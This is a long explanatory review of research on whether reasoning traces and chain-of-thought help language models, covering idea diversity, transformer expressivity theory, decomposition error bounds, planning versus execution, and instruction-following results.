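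Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, measured variety more directly. They asked 99 people to each give ten ideas for fitness products, one idea at a time, and ran 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o on the same task. A language model sorted every idea by area of fitness, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, using 28 categories in all. For example, a portable set of dumbbells to take on holiday falls under strength, convenience and traditional equipment.

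Psychologists call it fixation when early ideas hold back later ones. For example, a person who starts with a fitness tracker may then suggest nine more gadgets with sensors. Deng and colleagues measured fixation by how many new categories each idea added to a list. An idea could add up to three, but people averaged 1.020 and GPT-4o averaged 1.023. By this measure, one session of GPT-4o showed about as much fixation as one person.

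Chain-of-thought prompting reduced the model's fixation. In this study, the term means a fixed procedure in which the model writes short titles for its ideas, revises them to differ more, and then expands them into full descriptions. Deng and colleagues suggest that short titles give the model less text to imitate in later ideas, and that the revision step pushes it away from its usual themes.

This is probably the best evidence for decomposition in this area, because it separates choosing the ideas from describing them. GPT-4o was not trained as a reasoning model, so the benefit came from the procedure. But the prompt also includes an instruction to make the ideas different, which the ordinary prompt lacks, and that instruction might have helped without any titles. A reasoning model also may not follow these steps unless prompted to.

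### How similar separate answers are

When Deng and colleagues pooled the 99 sessions of GPT-4o, they looked much less varied. The people together covered 208 combinations of categories, while the model covered 89. Even the first ideas differed in variety, with those from ten people covering 14.3 categories on average and those from ten sessions covering 8.7.

For gpt-5.6-sol, a newer reasoning model from OpenAI, the figure was 4.2. Ten ideas that matched in area, need and form would cover only three categories, so the ten sessions began with almost the same kind of product. However, the two models differ in far more than reasoning.

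Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, were able to separate the trace from the training. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. All the copies in the study have 7 billion parameters and descend from the same base model, which had only learned to predict text. From there the training splits into three lines:

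- Think models learned to write traces by imitating about 2.3 million examples from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning.
- Instruct models started from the Think model's first stage, but then imitated about 2.2 million examples without traces, from a wider range of sources. The later stages were of the same kinds as in the Think line.
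- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no examples to imitate.

The researchers gave each model prompts from 15 tasks, including stories, summaries, mathematics and programming, and had it answer each prompt 16 times. They compared only the final answers, not the reasoning traces, and measured variety in four ways. The first was the number of different words and phrases, adjusted for length. The second was the average distance in meaning between two answers, from 0 for identical to 1 for very different. The third, the Vendi score, converted those distances into an effective number of different answers among the 16. For the fourth, they used a language model to check whether answers implied or contradicted one another.

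The average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.540 in the base model to 0.199 in the finished Think model, and the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. But vocabulary became much more varied, so the Think model was telling similar stories in different words. An LLM judge preferred its stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Most of this loss came at the first stage, when the model learned to imitate traces and answers from its two teachers. The Instruct model, which answers directly, also lost variety, ending at 0.202, so reasoning may not be what makes the stories more alike. This evidence is not fully independent, because the Instruct model had passed through the Think model's first stage. The RL-Zero models stayed at about 0.54, so reinforcement learning alone did not reduce the variety of stories. It did not improve them either,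 as the judge preferred them to the base model's only about half the time. The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety because their training had little effect on stories.

To test the effect of the trace itself, Karouzos and colleagues started the Think model's response with an empty thinking block, an opening marker followed immediately by a closing one. The model then answered without writing a trace, and its weights were unchanged. If writing a trace were making the answers similar, they should have become more varied without it.

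| Task | Distance: base model | Distance: Think | Distance: Think, no trace | Change in quality without trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 | −4% |
| General instructions | 0.319 | 0.146 | 0.161 | none |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | −48% |
| School mathematics | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 | −18% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.122 | 0.089 | −32% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.117 | 0.060 | −32% |

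Quality here means accuracy in mathematics and programming, and an LLM judge's preferences in the other rows. Removing the trace lowered accuracy by up to 32 points on the harder problems but made little difference to the quality of stories, similar to the results of story comparisons in other models.

The distance between stories rose by 0.046, about 13% of the distance that training had removed. It also rose when the researchers removed the trace from the two earlier Think models, by 0.026 and 0.018, so the effect is probably real. They suggest that the trace imposes a kind of narrative template. But most of the sameness remained without the trace, so that part must come from the weights.

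Karouzos and colleagues go further and say that suppressing the trace restores no diversity on any task, but their own figures for summaries contradict this. Suppressing it restored about two-thirds of the lost distance for the news summaries in the table, and more than four-fifths for summaries of Reddit posts. But the quality of the news summaries fell so sharply that much of their new variety may come from going wrong in different ways. In geometry and programming, answers became more alike without the trace.

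A loss of variety is not always bad, since wrong answers tend to differ from one another and a model that gives fewer of them may therefore vary less. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct programs for one set of programming problems, more than 90% of the apparent loss disappeared. In mathematics, 57% to 64% of it remained when they counted only correct answers. Stories have no correct answers, so the same calculation isn't possible for them, but some of the variety they lost may have been incoherence in the base model's stories.

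Distances between embeddings may also exaggerate how similar a model's answers are. In Deng and colleagues' example, two GPT-4o ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, had a similarity of 0.71 because their descriptions used the same terms, while two people's recommendations to eat fruit had a similarity of only 0.37. The gap between people and the model was two or three times as large when measured with embeddings as with categories, although both methods ranked the groups in the same order. The comparison of stories written with and without a trace is less likely to be affected, since the same model wrote both sets, presumably in much the same style.

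### Searching a large space one thought at a time

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that writing out thoughts leads to more varied ideas. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, illustrate it with a joke: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever makes up the joke has to find the punchline before writing the first word, by searching for a word related to both shoes and spies. They call this a leap of thought, which involves several random choices that have to fit together. The text of the joke does not record the search, which may even be "inherently hard to spell out".

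They built small artificial tasks to study such leaps. In one, the model learns a network of parents and children from examples, then has to name two children followed by the parent they share, which serves as the punchline. The score is the share of outputs that are valid, absent from the training examples and different from the model's other outputs. Models trained the usual way, to predict one token at a time, scored lower and copied more of their training examples than models trained to predict several tokens together.

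A trace is also written one token at a time. If finding a good association depends on weighing many links at once, listing candidates one by one may be a poor way to search. The list will probably start with the most obvious candidates, and it will include only a small share of the possibilities. The CREATE traces are consistent with this, since they cover only 20 or 30 names in thousands of tokens.

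But a trace could also make the leap easier. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that their task needs no leap if the parent comes first, because the model can then name any two of its children. A reasoning model can do the same with a joke by choosing the punchline in its trace and writing the question afterwards. This should help it write jokes that work, but whether the jokes vary would still depend on how much its choice of punchline varies from one session to the next. The experiments compare training methods and do not test traces, so both effects are still hypotheses for reasoning models.

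### Why lists can grow while sessions stay alike

When a model extends a list, the earlier ideas are in its prompt, so it can use its reasoning trace to compare new ideas with them and reject repeats. In a new session, it has no record of what it wrote in other sessions, so however long it reasons, it cannot deliberately avoid ideas it has already given to other people.

Reasoning could even make users' lists overlap more by making them longer. Suppose a model has a stock of 40 ideas, each equally likely to come up. Two lists of 18 ideas will share about 8 on average (18 × 18 ÷ 40), or 45% of each list. Two lists of 35 will share about 31, or 88%. Each user gets nearly twice as many ideas, but all the users together still have only 40.

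Assuming a completely fixed stock of ideas is too strict, because a model can sometimes combine facts into a connection it would not otherwise have produced. GPT-4.1's gains from repeated questions also show that separate sessions can add something new. The calculation shows only that the two findings are compatible, and they come from different models and tasks, mainly Claude on scientific questions and Olmo 3 on a mixture of others.

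If this account is right, sessions will vary more only when something differs between them before the model starts to write. Deng and colleagues gave each GPT-4o session a different, randomly chosen persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The 99 sessions then covered 208 combinations of categories, as many as the 99 people did. Personas made fixation within each session worse, because every idea came from the same point of view. Combining personas with the chain-of-thought procedure produced the most varied ideas, more varied than people's.

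Nagarajan and colleagues got a similar effect with meaningless random text. They put a different random string in front of each training example, then gave the trained model new random strings. Its outputs varied even when the program always chose the most probable next token, and on some tasks this worked better than the usual method of picking tokens at random.

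## How could writing out steps make a problem easier?

Turning on reasoning greatly improves a model's mathematics, lengthens its lists of ideas and hardly changes its short stories. Two theories of how written steps help might explain this pattern. One concerns how many operations a network can do in a row, and the other how many options it has to choose between at once. Researchers developed both for problems with a correct answer, so they apply only in part to creative work.

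### More operations in a row

Suppose a calculation starts with 7, doubles it, adds 3, multiplies by 4, subtracts 8, halves the result and adds 5. The running totals are 14, 17, 68, 60, 30 and 35. A tiny network with two layers, each of which can do one of these operations, only gets to 17 in a single forward pass, so it can only guess the answer. If it writes down 17, the next pass can read that number from the text and get to 60. If it then writes down 60, a third pass can get to 35. Writing out the intermediate results lets the two-layer network do six operations in a row.

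A real network faces the same limit, although its layers do not do exactly one operation each. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state", a stored result that the next pass can build on, so extra tokens can replace extra layers. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a proof by Li and colleagues that a network of fixed depth can, by writing a chain of thought, solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers.

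Some calculations need fewer steps in a row than they seem to. The six operations above amount to multiplying the starting number by 4 and adding 7, so a network that had learned this shortcut would need only two operations. A network can also add up a thousand numbers without doing 999 additions in a row, because it can add many pairs at the same time. It is difficult to tell which problems have no such shortcut.

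*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what theorists have proved about this. Theorists compare the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with circuits made of simple logic gates. Without a chain of thought, a transformer with realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, using gates for *and*, *or*, *not* and *majority* (which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1). The circuit may get wider as the input grows, but the number of gates cannot grow faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Researchers prove this limit on transformers by building a small circuit for each part of a transformer layer and joining the circuits together. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the combined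 circuit does too.

Suppose five travellers carry identical suitcases, one of them full of money, and a long text lists who swaps with whom. Working out who ends up with the money is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. A reader can solve it by remembering who has the money and updating that after each swap. This procedure is a finite-state machine, which reads the input once, in order, and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in (here, the five possible holders). A transformer that answers at once cannot simulate every finite-state machine, unless TC⁰ is larger than theorists believe. With a chain of thought, the model can write the holder's name after each swap, so each pass has to work out only one swap.

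How much a transformer gains depends on how much it can write:

| Tokens written for an input of length *n* | Example for *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | about 10 | Little or nothing more |
| Linear | about 1,000 | Also any problem that a finite-state machine can solve |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000 for *n*² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

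The examples leave out constant factors, and the last two rows assume a slightly idealised transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific problem where a logarithmic number of steps would help. With about *n*² steps, a transformer can check whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. This problem is also probably too hard to answer directly. For a prompt of 100 tokens, that is roughly 10,000 steps, which is within the range of current reasoning models.

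To prove the last row, theorists have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one at a time. The transformer cannot store the tape, so it writes a token for each step, recording which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the earlier moves, finds the last time the machine was in the same place and looks up what it wrote then. This works only because the tokens carry information. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) point out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer that writes filler tokens instead stays within TC⁰.

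Claims about what a transformer cannot do without a chain of thought depend on unproved conjectures. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta called it an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of theoretical results that an OpenAI model had produced by October, does not include an answer. Most theorists expect that TC⁰ does not contain them all, but if it did, a wide enough transformer could solve every problem in the table without writing out any steps.

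The limits also concern inputs that can grow without bound, and stories are short. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. A model with dozens of layers might do that in one pass if it had learned the method. The theorems describe what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, and a trained model that is free to write useful steps may not have learned to write them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the theorems to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge.

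Stories also differ from these problems in length. The theorems are about yes-or-no questions, which are answered in a single token. A story has hundreds of tokens, and the model can use the earlier ones to work out each new one, so it does a lot of work in sequence even without a trace. If the narrator of the farce mentions who has the money after each swap, the story serves as a chain of thought. This may be one reason reasoning adds so little to short fiction. A trace would be more useful for a mystery, where the model has to keep track of who has the money without telling the reader.

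### Smaller choices

Written steps could help even a network with plenty of layers, because each step may be an easier choice than the whole problem. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) gives a precise theory of this idea. It treats a question as a choice from a list of possible answers, and estimates how the risk of error grows with the length of the list.

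All possible questions can be pictured as points on a sea chart, where each island contains the questions that share an answer. The model is trained on some labelled points from each island and then has to predict which island a new point is on. Suppose there are four times as many islands, each as large as before, but the sea is the same size and the total number of labelled points is unchanged. Each island then has a quarter as many labelled points, so the nearest one with the right answer is about twice as far away. The islands are also about half as far apart, so the model's prediction has to change twice as sharply from place to place. These two effects multiply, making the error four times as large.

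A chart has two dimensions. In *d* dimensions, each effect grows as *m*^(1/*d*), where *m* is the number of possible answers, and together they give

error ∝ *m*^(2/*d*) × *D*^(−1/*d*)

where *D* is the number of training examples. The intrinsic dimension *d* is roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. It can be much smaller than the number of values that the network uses to represent them.

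Nadgir and colleagues tested the formula by training a model to sort the same images into different numbers of categories (*m*). When the categories were meaningful, the error rose roughly as *m*^0.31, which implies a dimension of about 6.5. When the categories were random, the error hardly depended on *m*. The formula does not apply to random categories because the images in each one are spread over many separate regions.

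The 2/*d* exponent depends on the islands keeping their size. If they shrank to make room for one another, the labelled points on each island would stay as close together as before, and the exponent would be 1/*d*. The error did follow the 2/*d* law in a test on artificial data of known dimension. The rest of the argument works with either exponent, although the numbers change.

Now suppose that a question has *N* possible answers. The model can choose among all of them at once, or it can make *n* choices in turn with *m* options each, where *N* = *m*^*n*. The chance of at least one wrong choice is no more than the sum of the chances at each step. Leaving out the factors that are the same in both cases, the errors are

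- one choice: *N*^(2/*d*)
- *n* steps: *n* × *m*^(2/*d*)

Since *N* = *m*^*n*, the error of one large choice is the product of the steps' errors, while the error of separate steps is their sum. The sum is usually smaller, but not when the errors are small (1.5 × 1.5 is less than 1.5 + 1.5). The following examples use relative units, not percentages.

| Dimension | Possible answers | How the model chooses | Relative error |
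|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | One choice among 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | Two steps with 8 options | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| 2 | 64 | Three steps with 4 options | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |
| 2 | 64 | Six steps with 2 options | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| 6 | 8 | One choice among 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | Three steps with 2 options | 3 × 1.26 ≈ 3.8 |
| 6 | 8,000 | One choice among 8,000 | 20 |
| 6 | 8,000 | Three steps with 20 options | 3 × 2.71 ≈ 8.1 |

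With six dimensions and eight answers, reasoning makes the result worse. Choosing between two options has an error of 1.26, not much less than the error of 2 for choosing among all eight, and the model has to make three such choices correctly. With 8,000 answers in the same six dimensions, reasoning steps help again.

To find the best number of options per step, note first that the steps should be equal, because numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all the same. With two dimensions, for instance, splitting 64 into a choice of 2 and a choice of 32 gives an error of 34, against 16 for two choices of 8. With equal steps, *n* = ln *N* / ln *m*, so the error is

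(ln *N* / ln *m*) × *m*^(2/*d*)

Writing *u* for ln *m*, the logarithm of this expression is a constant plus 2*u*/*d* − ln *u*. Its slope, 2/*d* − 1/*u*, is zero when *u* = *d*/2. The best number of options is therefore

*m*\* = e^(*d*/2)

and the best number of steps is *n*\* = (2/*d*) ln *N*. With two dimensions, *m*\* is about 2.7, between the 2 and the 4 that tie in the table. With six dimensions it is about 20, so eight answers are too few to be worth splitting. In general, splitting a choice into equal steps reduces the error only if *N* is greater than 2^*d*, which means more than 4 answers in two dimensions and more than 64 in six.

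If a model takes more than *n*\* steps, each step gets a little easier but the total error rises, so a model can reason for too long. Nadgir and colleagues confirmed this by training small transformers on artificial logic puzzles. Extra steps raised the error when each step had few options and lowered it when each had many. They also varied the prompt to make two ordinary language models write shorter or longer solutions to mathematics problems, and the error was mostly lowest at an intermediate length. This evidence is weaker because they chose the grouping of the AIME problems that gave the clearest pattern, and the hardest group still had no clear best length. They do not consider the result definitive.

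The theory cannot yet predict the best length for a real task, because its results are so sensitive to the dimension. For the images, the best number of options would be about 25 with Nadgir and colleagues' dimension of 6.5, but about 1,800 with a dimension of 15. They describe their value as close to an earlier estimate of 15 ± 5. They also acknowledge that both the dimension and the number of options per step are hard to measure for real tasks.

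Both error formulas give only upper limits. The theory treats the limit for a single choice as the actual error, so it does not prove that steps are better or worse in a particular case. It also assumes that every wrong step is final, although a reasoning model sometimes notices a mistake and corrects it.

### When many answers are acceptable

The theory assumes that each prompt has one correct answer, and that the model has already learned which next steps are plausible and only has to choose the right one. Both assumptions suit mathematics. The language model Qwen3-32B was about a tenth as uncertain about the next token in worked solutions to school problems as in ordinary English text. Nadgir and colleagues warn that their framework "may not fully capture divergent tasks, such as creative writing", where it is often unclear what the tree of possible steps would be, or whether there is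 one.

The error formula also fails when a request has many good answers. A request for a ghost story might suit a thousand different plots, so the sets of requests that suit each plot overlap, and the model's prediction no longer has to change sharply between them. The model can also learn from examples with other answers, because a plot that suits one request will often suit a similar one. Both effects that made a large choice risky are therefore weaker, which leaves less error for the steps to remove. If 60 out of 64 possible endings would work, a model that picks at random from all 64 will fail about 6% of the time.

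The theory measures errors, but the quality of a story matters more. A story can be dull without containing a single wrong choice. The theory also doesn't measure variety, since a model that gives everyone the same acceptable story makes no errors. This might explain why scores barely rose in the pilot study for R2-Write, even though the traces mostly split writing tasks into subgoals.

Some creative tasks, such as the CresOWLve puzzles, have a single right answer. Others have requirements that a draft can meet or fail, such as a rhyme scheme for a poem or a list of characters and objects that a story must include. Many stories can meet such a list, but as the list gets longer, a smaller share of drafts will meet all of it. If a draft has an 80% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements, it has only an 11% chance of meeting all ten. If dealing with the requirements one at a time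 raised each chance to 98%, the chance of meeting all ten would rise to 82%.

A detective story is an example of how such a task can closely match the theory. Suppose there are four suspects, four weapons and four rooms, and the clues already in the text rule out all but one of each, leaving one of 64 possible solutions. If the dimension were two, the error would be 64 for choosing the whole solution at once and 12 for choosing the culprit, the weapon and the room in turn, as in the table. Choosing them in turn works this way only if the clues about each are separate. If one clue shows that the cook could not have used the rope, an early choice can leave no valid option for a later one. The model then has to go back and try another suspect, so it needs search as well as decomposition.

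If the theory applies to these parts of writing, reasoning should help a model meet a story's requirements more than it improves the prose.

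## Does the help come from planning the work or from carrying it out?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of a multi-step task into planning, which is deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution, which is carrying them out. A crime writer is planning when she decides that the cook will steal a key in chapter two and lose it in chapter nine. Execution includes writing the chapters and remembering in chapter five that the cook still has the key.

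The claim that reasoning tokens break a problem into easier parts is mostly about planning, but in mathematics most of the benefit comes from carrying out the plan. Models can usually write a correct plan but often can't carry it out without writing down the intermediate results. The evidence for creative work is less direct and comes from brainteasers and instructions about the form of a text.

### Where written steps helped

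Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched the papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering, in 1,218 experiments. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words), 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.1 without it and 56.8 with it.

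The researchers then ran their own tests with 14 models and 20 datasets, and found much the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but there was little or no gain on common-sense questions, such as where on a river you can catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, a median of about 62% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Only about a tenth of the questions involved an equals sign. The share varied widely between models. It was around 95% near the top of the range (94% for Llama 3.1 70B), but 58% for GPT-4o and only 10% for Llama 2 7B.

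Some of the other tasks test decomposition better, because they split easily into parts but need no calculation. Chains of thought brought no overall gain on MuSiQue, where a model has to look up several facts in turn, but they helped on StrategyQA, which was designed to reward splitting a question into parts. They also helped on a set of murder mysteries in which the culprit must have a motive, the means and an opportunity. In nine models that saw worked examples first, the average gain on the mysteries was about 7 points.

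The test closest to creative writing was BiGGen Bench, where models write long answers and an LLM judge scores them from 1 to 5. Sprague and colleagues asked the models to plan each answer before writing it, and showed the judge only the answer. The share of answers scoring at least 4 rose only slightly.

### What a plan is worth on its own

Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution by having models write a formal plan and then testing three ways of carrying it out. In one problem, Courtney counts 48 people and Kelly objects that this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is a short Python program, which here would divide 48 by 1.2 without giving the result. Either the model answered at once, it worked through the program in steps, or the researchers ran the program on a computer. In logic problems, the plan was a list of formal statements, and a theorem prover carried it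 out instead.

| Correct answers (%) | Direct answer | Plan, then direct answer | Plan, then written steps | Ordinary chain of thought | Plan, run by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4o mini | 32.8 | 39.3 | 92.0 | 94.2 | 90.5 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1 | 19.6 | 78.7 | 86.4 | 80.3 |
| GSM8K with larger numbers, GPT-4o mini | 12.3 | 17.4 | 51.5 | 52.2 | 70.4 |
| Logic (ContextHub), GPT-4o mini | 44.3 | 56.2 | 63.2 | 59.2 | 90.7 |
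| Logic (ContextHub), Llama 3.1 70B | 50.0 | 53.5 | 65.5 | 67.5 | 91.7 |

On GSM8K, writing a plan raised GPT-4o mini's score by only 6.5 points, about a tenth of the gain from an ordinary chain of thought. Executing the plans in Python gave the right answer 90.5% of the time, so the model could nearly always write down what to calculate, but it usually got the calculation wrong if it had to answer at once. With larger numbers, Python also carried out the plans much better than the model did, even when the model wrote out its steps.

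This is strong evidence that finding a way to split the problem is not the main source of the gain in school mathematics. Writing the program already splits the problem into parts, yet the score hardly changes. The gain could still come from solving the parts in turn, which is also part of decomposition. A model that writes a plan without intermediate results still has to do all the operations at once, so it misses the benefit that theories of written steps predict.

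Planning accounts for more of the gain in logic. On the ContextHub problems in the table, the plan alone gave GPT-4o mini four fifths of the gain from a chain of thought, but it gave Llama 3.1 70B only a fifth. These problems describe a situation in ordinary language, so turning it into formal statements may be a large part of solving them.

Sprague and colleagues conclude that chains of thought help when a task's steps require a lot of tracing and calculation. Most plans for short stories need little of either, unless the plot depends on who has or knows what at each point.

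### What changes when models learn to reason

The models in these tests were prompted to work step by step, but none was a reasoning model. Sprague and colleagues suggested that heavier training might extend the benefit to more kinds of tasks. The CresOWLve results support this suggestion, since those puzzles need little calculation and GPT-5.4 still solved far more of them with reasoning on.

Reasoning models are also far better at execution. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99, then a list of words whose numbers they had to add up. The list gave the models the plan and the dictionary gave them the knowledge, so the task tested only execution. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps. DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. In theory, a network can do such sums without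 writing anything, so V3 fell well short of what is possible.

Small improvements in execution matter a great deal in a long task. If every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the result, the number of steps that a model can complete half the time is

*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

This gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy does not stay constant, because mistakes lead to more mistakes. When they put wrong totals earlier in a conversation, models that answered directly made more errors later, and larger models were no less prone to this. Reasoning models were not affected. One plot mistake in a long story might similarly lead to others, but the researchers tested only sums.

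Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan, so none of this shows that planning is unimportant. In *Explore-Execute Chain*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a brief plan and then carry it out in a separate phase. When they trained it further on the planning phase alone, its accuracy on medical questions rose by up to 14.5%. Choosing the right approach probably takes more specialist knowledge in medicine than in school arithmetic. However, the same model handles both phases, so the extra training may also have changed how it carries out the plan.

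### Insight and brute force in brainteasers

A better plan may save a lot of work without changing the answer. Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, using the 250 mathematical and 250 logical brainteasers that users of the website Braingle had rated hardest. Students from a mathematics club removed the ambiguous ones, leaving 242 mathematical and 236 logical puzzles.

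In one puzzle, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, and moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's. OpenAI's o3 worked out from the other clues that the amounts are in the ratio 7 to 5, then wrote that "a direct check" gave the answer, which the researchers take to mean that it tried all the possible values. When the prompt ruled out brute force, o3 expressed the moving digit as an equation. For a six-digit amount, the last five digits then equal 38,461 times the first digit, divided by 5, so the first digit must be 5 and Sue has $538,461.

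Han and colleagues define a brute-force solution as one that searches through the possibilities until something works, and a creative solution as one that uses an insight to make the problem smaller. They had o3 read every solution and decide whether it used brute force. These are the results when the prompt simply asked for all the steps:

| Solutions by | Maths: correct | Maths: brute force | Logic: correct | Logic: brute force |
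|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.0% | 40.8% | 37.8% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 20.0% | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 24.1% | 49.2% | 21.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 79.6% | 13.0% | 68.4% | 17.9% |
| People (on Braingle) | – | 13.2% | – | 10.0% |

R1 appears to use brute force half as often as V3, which shares its base model. This may not mean that training for reasoning leads to better plans, because R1 often gave only a final answer, and a judge can't find brute force in a solution that contains no working. Han and colleagues left R1 out of their count of the steps in models' solutions for the same reason. R1 may have searched just as much in its trace, and so may o3. The rates for o3 also leave out some of the hardest mathematical puzzles, because it returned no response to them.

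The label also measures less than the paper's title suggests. The judge decided only whether a solution used brute force, so long, routine algebra gets the same label as a brilliant shortcut. When the prompt gave no credit for brute force, o3's brute-force rate in mathematics fell from 13.0% to 6.3% while its accuracy stayed at 79.6%. o3 may have found more insights, or it may only have presented its solutions differently.

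Han and colleagues also gave o3 correct human solutions and asked it to break them into steps. It did this well in the 30 examples they checked by hand, and it could do so even for problems it had failed to solve. This is much easier than planning, because the finished solution already contains the insight. Models also differed in which steps they labeled creative. In the human solutions to the hardest mathematical puzzles, o3 labeled an average of 2.1 out of 7.8 steps creative, and R1 labeled 3.9 out of 7.8.

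Han and colleagues tested more directly whether planning is the obstacle by giving models the high-level steps and asking for the full solution. They report that models could then solve the hardest problems they had previously failed. If so, planning matters more in brainteasers than in school mathematics, but the paper gives no success rates for this test.

It does give figures for hints, which helped only modestly. A hint raised R1's score in mathematics from 66.8% to 72.4% and o3's from 79.6% to 82.8%, while V3's fell by two points. On the 50 hardest puzzles, hints didn't change R1's or o3's score. A hint contains less than a full list of steps, so these figures don't contradict the claim, but they support it only weakly.

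A model can also have all the information it needs and work carefully, but plan to use the information in a poor order. One puzzle asks for a six-digit number and includes a long clue about the sum of six rearrangements of its digits. Across the six numbers, each digit appears once in every position, so the sum is 111,111 times the total of the digits. Starting with this clue leaves few candidates. o3 saved it for last, perhaps because it was the longest, and added up the six numbers to check a candidate it had already found.

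### Following instructions about form

Requests for stories and poems often include rules about form, such as a word limit or a fixed last line. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tested how well models follow such rules. The test set was IFEval, which has 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a program can check. The main tests compared results with reasoning on and off for five sizes of Qwen3.

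Qwen3 is well suited to comparing the same weights with reasoning on and off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that Qwen3's developers trained it to work in both modes, and that it has learned to answer directly when an empty thinking block comes first. Switching reasoning off may not remove all of it, though, because models can still reason in the answer itself. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that they keep doing so even when told not to.

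When Qwen3 reasoned, the share of prompts where it followed every instruction fell by 0.6 to 3.5 points, depending on the model's size. The result changed on many more prompts than that, with 10% to 20% switching between pass and fail. For Qwen3-8B, 5.2% of prompts went from fail to pass and 6.5% from pass to fail. Some of these switches may mean little, since almost any change to a prompt can change whether a borderline answer passes.

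Senthil Kumar then grouped the types of instruction and repeated the test with four of Tencent's Hunyuan models. The table shows how many percentage points the pass rate changed when reasoning was turned on.

| Group | Examples | Qwen3 | Qwen3, answers of similar length | Hunyuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | Number of words, frequency of a letter | +5.3 | +3.6 to +4.7 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
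| Precision (9 types) | No commas, all capitals, exact last phrase | −8.5 | −1.6 to −2.3 | −5.3 to −9.6 |
| Neutral (11 types) | Number of paragraphs, forbidden words | +0.6 | 0.0 to +1.9 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

The Qwen3 figures exaggerate the contrast, because Senthil Kumar grouped the instructions after seeing which ones reasoning had helped or harmed in those same models. The Hunyuan results are better evidence because the groups were already fixed, and all four models did better on planning and worse on precision.

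It's less clear that reasoning improves planning at the expense of precision. Most of the loss in precision disappears when the answers with and without reasoning have similar lengths. A longer answer has more places for a stray comma, so length probably explains much of the loss. But this comparison leaves out the cases where reasoning changed the length most, so it may underestimate reasoning's effect on precision. A small loss remains even at similar lengths, but these figures contain no evidence that better planning causes it.

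"Planning" is also used unusually here, to cover tasks such as reaching a word limit or using a letter a certain number of times. These mainly require keeping count, which Sinha and colleagues would call execution. Writing a set number of paragraphs, sentences or bullet points also requires counting, but these tasks are in the neutral group because reasoning had no consistent effect on them. The gains are therefore compatible with Sprague and colleagues' finding that written steps mainly help a model keep track of its work.

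Discussing a rule in the trace did not guarantee that the model followed it. Senthil Kumar used a small search model to measure how closely any part of a trace matched the instruction. For planning instructions, this measure had a correlation of only about 0.02 with success. The closest matches were in the 39 cases where the model passed without reasoning and failed with it. The search model measures relevance, not the quality of the reasoning, so the traces may have discussed the right rule badly.

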